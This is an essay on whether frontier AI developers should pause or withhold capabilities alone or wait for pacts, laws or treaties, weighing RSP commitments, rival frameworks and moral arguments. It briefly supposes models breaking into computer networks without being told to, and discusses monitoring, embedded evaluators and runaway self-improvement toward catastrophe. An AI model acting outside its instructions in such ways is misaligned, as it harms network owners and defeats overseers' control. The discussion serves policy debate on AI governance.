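# Should an AI company wait for multilateral agreement before holding back or releasing a capability?

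## The two questions a firm faces

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models write software, carry out research tasks and find weaknesses in computer systems. These skills can cause harm if a person misuses the model or if the model acts outside its instructions. A developer can hold back a capability it thinks is dangerous, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. It therefore has to choose between acting alone and waiting for rivals and governments to agree on common limits. This choice became practical in 2026, when several companies delayed training runs or releases.

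Suppose a developer is about to train its next model. Tests of the current model suggest that the next one could break into computer networks without being told to, and the company's safety staff doubt that their safeguards would hold. Rivals are close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match that developer's best model. If the lead is four months, a six-week delay uses up about a third of it.

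The company's managers must decide whether to stop or slow the work, and whether to deploy the resulting model. Restraint means choosing not to train, use internally, release or sell a capability that the company could have. Deployment means putting a model to use inside the company, with selected customers or with the public. Suppose the managers adopt a rule that they will wait for multilateral agreement before doing either.

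Waiting for multilateral agreement leads to opposite conduct depending on whether a company applies the principle to restraint or to deployment. A company that waits to restrain itself keeps building until its rivals have agreed to slow down too, while one that waits to deploy keeps its model on its own machines until there are common rules for releasing such models. If agreement takes eighteen months, the first company builds stronger models all that time before any limit applies, and the second goes without selling what it made. Both situations continue indefinitely if agreement never comes.

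Saying that a developer "should wait for multilateral agreement" therefore means little without saying what the developer does in the meantime. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that they expected the company to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under this approach, Anthropic would wait for the others before holding back. It commits Anthropic to nothing while they carry on, and it leaves open what Anthropic should do with the models it finishes.

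A company can also wait for agreement on both questions at once, continuing to train models but releasing nothing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, came close to describing this approach. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under this approach, the gap between what a company had and what the public knew about would grow. Whether that is safer than releasing depends a good deal on how the company uses the model internally.

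### Where a company can hold back

A company can hold back at several points between planning a model and selling it. Amodei's proposals for a US law, published on 30 November 2026, would require a risk assessment at three of them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists these as the start of training, the start of internal use and general release. Giving selected customers access is another point, between the last two. The points differ in what the company gives up, and even more in what an outsider can see.

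Training comes first. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning then shapes what the model does by rewarding success on tasks. A company can postpone, shrink or stop either stage, and outsiders have little chance of noticing. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that they use general-purpose inputs, such as chips that can also serve customers. They distinguish detecting a run, which means noticing that it is happening, from verifying that another party is keeping its commitment. They think even detection, the lower standard, is much harder for AI than for earlier weapons.

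A delay is even harder to observe. When Anthropic moved the start of a pretraining run from November 2026 to January, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. This is a good objection, though the post itself partly answers it. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, the blogger accepts that the company moved something. This is weak evidence by the standards of arms control, and it exists only because the company happened to be going public.

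Internal use is the stage that outsiders most easily forget. A model that a company decides not to release may still write its code and run its experiments, and so help build the next model. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Restraint on internal use can also be narrow. Anthropic said in November that for fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it would still use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches points out that the company draws the line between the two sorts of research, and that Amodei named nobody who would check the fourteen days. Such a rule is harder to check from outside than a limit on training, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, while the jobs a model does are recorded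 only in the company's own logs.

One proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee: a desk, a badge, a company laptop, and the right to talk to staff. Under Amodei's plan, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes it, they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. They could in principle see a postponed run or a breach of the fourteen-day rule, but how much they see in practice is less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but thinks the evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies are guarding their intellectual property.

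Access for selected customers is easier to see, since the customers know about it and some will talk. It also doesn't reliably keep others out. Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public in April 2026, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

Outsiders can see a public release, but they cannot tell a model that a company has withheld from one that is late or never existed. People know that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because OpenAI said so, but accounts of the decision differ. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) treats it as part of an effort to slow the technology down, and quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief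 executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The same post relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the underlying base model for further training and for later generations, which would continue the line of development behind the withheld product.

Releases also differ in whether the company can take them back. If customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, which can often correct part of the mistake if the release came too early. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own hardware. Altman gave this as a reason for care when OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled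 back."

### What a company might wait for

"Agreement" can mean a pact between companies, a national law, or a treaty between states. These bind different parties and take different lengths of time to put in place.

A pact binds only the companies that join. The closest thing to one in late 2026 is a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three meant to set it up without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not settled who could join or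 whether the body would run tests itself, and they did not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes. None of the body's reported functions would limit how fast anyone may train, so a pact on pace would require a further agreement. Rivals who agree to slow down together also have to consider competition law.

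A national law binds every company within its reach, including those that opposed it. But a company that says it will slow down "when there is a law" could mean any of several laws, which would affect it very differently. Measures from California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* details a stronger proposal that Anthropic made in June 2026, under which a government agency could block or pull a model that posed unacceptable risk. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's November proposals added a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Common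 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

For a company worried about being overtaken, the weakness of a national law is that it largely stops at the border. The US government can forbid a training run in Texas, but it needs the Chinese government's agreement to prevent one in Shenzhen.

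States make binding agreements of this sort by treaty. Negotiators settle a text, and governments then sign it. By signing, a state usually announces an intention to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It is usually bound by the terms only when it ratifies, formally declaring its consent after whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that approval is a vote of two thirds of the senators present. Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993, needed sixty-five ratifications, and took effect in April 1997.

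No state has to join a treaty. A state refuses if it decides not to sign, or signs and then decides not to ratify, and the treaty's terms do not bind it. A state that has joined can usually withdraw by giving formal notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a withdrawing state must give ninety days' notice and name the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk, but no court has to accept its reasons.

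Companies do not sign treaties, and a treaty generally binds them only when a state writes its treaty obligations into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty bans the state from doing, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The US Congress passed a law to do this in October 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty took effect. Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaty terms without a further statute, but criminal penalties generally require one.

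A treaty on AI would need a text, signatures, enough ratifications, and then a law in each country that has a frontier developer. An AI company cannot take any of these steps itself and can only ask governments to take them. If its own state refused, the company would stay free even if all its foreign rivals were bound. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Their letter, which thezvi prints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not call for anyone to slow down yet.

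The length of the wait might also depend on what the treaty would contain. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors would be harder still. A ban on a few uses would do little for the developer with the worrying test results, since its rivals could sign it and go on training as before. To help that developer, an agreement would also need to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides, as Anthropic notes of any credible pause.

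The kind of agreement worth waiting for depends on which rival the company fears. A pact or a federal law might be enough if the rival is an American competitor a few months behind, but if the rival is Chinese, the company needs its own government to reach a deal with Beijing. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

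A company about to train its next model has four main options. It can keep building but commit to slowing down once its rivals verifiably do the same (conditional restraint). It can stop whether or not anyone follows (unilateral restraint). It can stop alone, invite others to join, and resume on a set date if they have not (a time-limited pause). Whatever it decides about training, it can also withhold a finished capability from customers until others have agreed on common rules for releasing it.

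## The case for waiting until rivals agree before slowing down

Suppose the developer with the worrying test results stops training for a year while its rivals carry on. By the end, a rival has probably built a model about as capable as the one the developer declined to build. People who favour conditional restraint think this can be worse than if the careful developer had kept going.

Those who favor waiting argue that the total danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If one company refuses to build a model that can break into computer networks, the networks stay safe only if nobody else builds one. The company that stops also gives up things that were useful to everyone. It no longer has one of the best models on which to study how such models go wrong. Officials have less reason to ask its advice, and other companies have less reason to copy its safety practices. The developers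 that continue are on average less careful than the group was before, and the least careful of them set the pace for the rest. On this view, the careful company should continue until all of them can stop together.

The case for waiting consists mostly of factual claims, and some of them could easily be wrong. It depends, for example, on how the danger adds up across companies. Suppose five developers each have a separate 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by losing control of a model or letting thieves copy it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6% a year. If one developer stops and the other four behave as before, the chance falls to about 7.8%, so stopping alone does some good. But if the catastrophe would come from whichever company first builds a certain kind of model, one company's stopping mostly changes who gets there first, and the odds may get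 worse if that company was the most careful. The case for waiting is much stronger in this second situation.

The loss to research is also uncertain. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the claim most strongly in September 2026: "You can't do safety from second place." Shapira discusses the line with a former employee of the UK AI Security Institute in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* The institute is itself a partial counterexample, because it is a government body that trains no frontier models, yet it evaluated the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. But it needed Anthropic's cooperation, and a company that had fallen behind could not count on its rivals to cooperate in the same way. Such a company would at least keep its existing models, which would remain close to the frontier for some months.

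When one company stops, its rivals might speed up to take its customers, slow down because they face less competition, or follow its example. People who argue for waiting assume that rivals rarely follow.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to slow down on its own if necessary. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, and said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

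Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. Anthropic justifies the change with the argument for waiting. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

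Anthropic's old policy required it to have the necessary safeguards or stop, but there was an exception. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic omits this exception when it describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

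In its new policy, Anthropic publishes plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It also publishes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

For some capabilities, Anthropic's plans differ little from its recommendations. For example, it expects to continuously meet its own recommendation for models that could help someone with a basic technical degree make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. The difference is largest for models that could do the work of a leading team of AI researchers, the capability level that worries it most. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's most trusted staff and hackers backed by a leading state. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security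 research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test how its models behave, and publish what it finds, but it does not guarantee that this would be enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
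| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
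| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the situation in the last row, which covers whatever the other three leave out. People usually mean this situation when they talk about an AI race. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. It added a statement to that effect in April 2026, describing that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

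The promise to delay while in the lead is narrow in practice. Anthropic does not define a significant lead, and Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with so small a lead will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. If it does delay, the promise stops applying once the company believes its lead has shrunk enough, even if the model is still not safe.

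Anthropic also defines "highly capable" narrowly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's own contribution to research has probably doubled the rate of AI progress. A model that could break into computer networks without being told to, but met neither condition, would not trigger the promise. The developer in the running example could therefore adopt Anthropic's policy in full and still have no duty to wait.

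Anthropic has changed this threshold since February. At first, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. That change fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that it has had trouble defining the threshold. But a company that can redefine the threshold has considerable control over whether it ever has to delay.

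The policy makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to continue quietly on the grounds that others would do it anyway, although it can't force the company to stop. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its contribution to the total is small, it must explain publicly how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board must approve the decision, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

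The obvious complaint is that Anthropic kept its promise to slow or stop while it was easy to keep, then dropped it when it was about to constrain the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays criticisms by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, which include the abandoned commitment. The timing partly supports the complaint. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so the company dropped its promise in the same month that it began withholding its most dangerous model. It is unclear whether the old rules would have required anything more. But Anthropic held the model back without any promise and, in Amodei's view, gave up much of a several-month lead, which counts in its favour.

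In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists that delay among Anthropic's costly decisions, along with aggressive filtering of biology requests and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that they cost Anthropic a lot. These decisions also suggest that Anthropic doesn't apply the argument for waiting very consistently. It has acted alone several times when it could bear the cost, and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay on pacing, in November, came with further unilateral steps.

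I think the more serious damage is to the value of such promises generally.

Conditional restraint works only if rivals believe each other's commitments, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can withdraw a well-publicised commitment by issuing a new version of a document. A competitor would have to consider this when deciding whether to trust Anthropic's current promises and slow down.

### What other developers have promised

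OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written competitors into their safety rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She describes this as permission to cut corners when someone else does, which is harsher than the framework's wording. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

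Two companies that both followed this rule should not drive each other's standards down, since neither could drop below the other. But a company without such a rule could lead the others to lower their standards to just above its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the rule's conditions are met.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society much less if only some developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

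OpenAI and Anthropic both let rivals' conduct change their commitments, but from different starting points. OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may lower them if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic starts from what it is willing to do alone and promises to do more if its rivals behave well. The practical result may be similar for a company that fears being undercut, but OpenAI needs evidence of a rival's bad conduct before it can lower its safeguards, while Anthropic has to delay only if there is evidence that its rivals are behaving well or that it has a clear lead. So when the companies know little about each other's conduct, OpenAI's rule keeps its safeguards in place and Anthropic's allows it to continue.

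Leaders of these companies have also said that they would join a general pause. At Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He answered "I think so", and added that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, which is hard (transcribed in Shapira, *Special Report*). Anthropic's June statement about slowing down alongside its rivals came closer to a commitment because it described the company's own conduct.

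An interview answer like Hassabis's is hard to weigh. Shapira reports that Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, later replied with a hostile meme to a post supporting a coordinated slowdown. One employee's joke is weak evidence of company policy, but Shapira reasonably asks whether Hassabis was speaking for the company or only for himself.

The more general objection is that "we would stop if the others did" is easy to say. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." If each company is carrying on only because its rivals are, the companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and they mainly need a way to reassure one another. If each would carry on even if all its rivals stopped, because it would then win the market, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need someone to enforce an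 agreement. In either case, a company looks responsible by saying that it would stop if the others did, so outsiders can learn very little from the statement about which game the companies are playing.

Rivals can learn more from a company's other actions. A company that really wants a mutual pause can admit inspectors, define what would trigger the pause and support laws that would bind it, all before its rivals have agreed to anything and with little loss of its lead. A company that expects to cheat has good reason to do the opposite. This is partly why embedded evaluators are useful, provided they can see enough to report a breach.

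According to Shapira, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers eventually signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Its request for government support in building the tools for a slowdown fits the case for waiting well. Anyone who thinks AI development may need to slow down, but that no company can safely slow down alone, should want a working way to verify a slowdown as soon as possible. Without one, a company that has promised to stop when others verifiably stop would never have to keep that promise. But someone could also sign the letter while thinking that companies should already have stopped, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many of these employees favour waiting.

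### Staying in the race in case a pause fails

Scott Alexander, who is not opposed to a pause, published the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in March 2026. In it, a character who supports a negotiated pause with China is repeatedly told that America can't pause alone. The supporter agrees that a unilateral pause wouldn't work. He wants each country to monitor the other's data centres, and both to settle in advance what would start and end a pause. Under his proposal, companies could keep running their existing models throughout. He also thinks China has the stronger incentive to accept because it is losing the race.

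Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA*, from autumn 2026, discusses people who want companies to stop whether or not anyone joins them. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He defines it, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, as the view that any company worried about alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a moral duty to stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it. On this view, worried employees should also quit, even if they work on safety, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others carry on.

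Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A, and everything people might do without one Plan C. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. According to thezvi's summary, he concludes that in a large share of the futures that go well, careful companies stayed near the front and did a decent job of alignment under pressure. If those companies have all stopped and their safety staff have all resigned, nobody is left to do that job. People should therefore campaign for a global pause while preparing for life without one. thezvi rejects much of the post but concedes that its best point is the importance of this fallback.

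The disagreement depends on how much a careful company would raise the chance of a global pause by stopping, and how much it would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that humanity avoids catastrophe 95% of the time with a pause and 75% of the time without one. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 79%. If the company's stopping raised the chance of a pause to 25% and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise to 80%. But stopping might also lower the 75% figure, and if it fell by more than about 1.3 percentage points, stopping would do more harm than good. Alexander's conclusion follows easily from numbers like these.

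Someone more pessimistic about alignment would get a different answer. If humanity avoids catastrophe only 25% of the time without a pause, the same five-point rise in the chance of a pause is worth much more, and stopping would be the better choice unless it cut the fallback's success rate by more than about 4.7 points. The calculation also assumes that stopping makes a global pause more likely, which Alexander doubts. According to thezvi, Alexander thinks SURA may reduce the chances even of Plan A.

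Alexander is fairly optimistic about the fallback. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he put his overall probability of doom at 25% and gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander's 90% applies only to a version of the plan much better than the one he expects, so it isn't an estimate of how well an ordinary race would go. His argument also doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop for a limited time and resume if nobody followed.

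The fallback requires a careful company to do more than keep up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026), a reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in stages. Careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and focus fully on making one system safe. They release that system at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. Anthropic's promise to delay for as long as it has a significant lead has much the same structure. In both cases a company builds a lead to gain time for safety work later, and the size of the lead determines how much time it has.

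Vitalik objects that any company that believes it is one of the good ones can adopt this plan. He compares it with the openly nationalist argument that America should race ahead to dominate, and thinks the two lead to the same conduct despite their very different tone. He also argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's own older essays, which favored methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for both, such as violence. Racing is the second kind of method, because a reckless company that believes it is careful can race just as well.

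This is a strong objection to the plan as a general rule. It matters less to someone with good independent evidence about which companies are careful, but such evidence is scarce when most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves.

Alexander replied that he does favour bargaining. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. If they don't agree, they will be racing each other at the most dangerous point. Even the plan for a world without a global agreement therefore depends on a smaller agreement between direct competitors.

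## The case for stopping even if no one else does

Alexander's fallback requires a careful company to keep building something it thinks might kill everyone. People who want that company to stop, whatever its rivals do, usually start by arguing that it has no moral right to risk the lives of people who never consented.

People routinely impose risks on strangers without their consent, as drivers do on pedestrians, so lack of consent can't be the whole objection. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, since most pedestrians also benefit from cars and the same traffic laws protect everyone. A company training a dangerous model does much worse, because the people at risk can't opt out and have no vote in its decisions. The company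 could answer that these people would also benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods, but it would still be deciding for them how much danger those benefits are worth.

The size of the danger also matters. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts on average to eight million deaths. Many researchers think the chance is far higher. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He thinks present models pose little risk but worries about what they may help to build.

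### "If I don't, someone else will"

A company with close rivals can reply that the public will face this danger whatever the company does. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that no villager would notice the one bean he took. Glover thought this excuse absurd and held each bandit responsible for his share of the total harm.

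The example fits AI companies if each creates a separate risk of catastrophe. Each company then adds to the total risk, so it is false that one company's stopping makes no difference. That excuse is stronger if the companies are all racing towards the same dangerous model, because a rival might do the same harm a few months later. Glover judged acts by their results, so he could not rule the excuse out in such cases. But he also pointed out that it ignores side effects, such as the influence of one person's refusal on others. For AI, even a few months' delay is a considerable side effect if safety researchers can use the time.

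In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams argued against judging actions only by their results. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only results matter, George should accept, because he would do the work more slowly. Williams objected that George is responsible for his own acts in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's. He thought it was an attack on George's integrity to demand that he drop his deepest convictions whenever, because of someone else's plans, doing so would lead to better results.

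George's situation closely resembles a careful developer's, but integrity doesn't settle what the developer should do. Some people joined Anthropic because they believed AI needed careful builders, and they might feel that leaving would betray their convictions. A company also may not have integrity in the sense that a person does, so the argument from integrity applies better to employees. The argument also gives George a reason to refuse without showing that his refusal makes anyone safer.

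Vitalik objects to the race on the basis of the Golden Rule, which he takes to mean treating others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This reasoning fails the Golden Rule because if managers at OpenAI and Google think the same way, they could all be right about their rivals and still produce a race that none of them wanted. However, a company can't use the Golden Rule to predict what will happen if it alone follows the rule.

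Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, uses the harshest moral language of the well-known writers in this debate. In his 2 November 2026 reply to Alexander, he calls building something that might kill everyone "rather deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself whatever the results, and fully rejects the excuse that someone else would do it. But he says he is not a deontologist, and he accepts that a cost-benefit case might at some point justify building it anyway, provided the builders have a "damn good reason" and don't pretend that what they are doing is fine. He and Alexander therefore disagree mainly about whether the reasons for continuing are good enough.

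Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's duty changes when others don't do their part. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that helping others is a shared project in which each person owes a fair share. If other people give nothing to famine relief, a donor must still give, but need not give more to make up for them. By contrast, Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) argues that a bystander must save a drowning child even if others could do so and won't, and that by the same reasoning a donor may have to make up for everyone who gives nothing.

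On Murphy's view, an AI company must still do its share if its rivals don't stop, but it need not sacrifice more than it would lose if everyone complied. It would lose more by stopping alone, because customers could go to a rival, so a company that accepts Murphy's view could conclude that it owes only a short or partial stop. On Singer's view, the company must do whatever does the most good given what its rivals will actually do. If Alexander is right that careful companies need to stay near the front, then it must carry on.

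But Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, and the duty not to harm people is stricter. A factory may not poison a river just because the factories upstream do, even if it would lose customers by disposing of its waste safely. Some duties of restraint do seem to depend on what others do. A fisherman who keeps to a catch limit that everyone else ignores loses income and may save no fish, and many people would say he has to keep to it only once enough others do. Training a dangerous model seems closer to poisoning the river, since the company creates the danger itself, but the fishing comparison fits better if a rival would soon create exactly the same danger.

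### How stopping alone could reduce the danger

If the leading developer is four months ahead and stops, the best model in the world does not improve for about four months, until a rival catches up. If the company in third place stops, there is no such delay. Its absence might still slow the others a little, since they would have one less competitor to fear and one less source of ideas to copy. It might also help them, because its customers and some of its researchers would be looking for another company. Zvi thinks racing obviously uses up some valuable time, but considers it an open question how much time and how valuable that time is.

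Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Precautions such as closer monitoring and delays cost money, and he thinks companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he would save the lead for later. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He is probably right that a lead makes precautions easier to afford. But a lead improves safety only if the company uses it to take precautions, and a company that keeps saving its lead for the next model may never do so.

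A stop could also help by convincing people that the danger is real. Any company can say that it is worried. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) notes that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and concludes that the public should ignore whatever they say about risk. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin complains that Anthropic publicly favours regulation but circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would have to prove an imminent risk to a single court before it could halt training, and each order would lapse after 45 days.

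A company that stops gives better evidence that it believes its models are dangerous than one that only issues warnings. If it privately thought they were safe, it would be giving up profits it fully expected to earn, whereas a company that expects disaster has less to lose by stopping. Outsiders can draw this conclusion only if they know the company could have continued. Otherwise they may suspect a failed training run or a shortage of chips. Even a convincing stop shows only that the managers are sincere, and they could still be mistaken.

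Many of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence want a treaty rather than companies stopping one at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an enforced international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the title is right, one company stopping saves nobody in the end unless the others stop too. But a careful company would also gain nothing by building superintelligence first, because its model would kill everyone as surely as a careless rival's. Their view therefore gives a company no safety reason to keep building while it waits for a treaty.

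Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says a pause should come before any further plan. "You don't make the problem worse before you figure out your plan", she told Shapira, a volunteer for the group, in an interview. This is a reason for a company to stop at once, but the group takes its demands mainly to Congress. Shapira remembers that before Coxon resigned, an official told the group's volunteers, "we're not doing the treaty, okay?"

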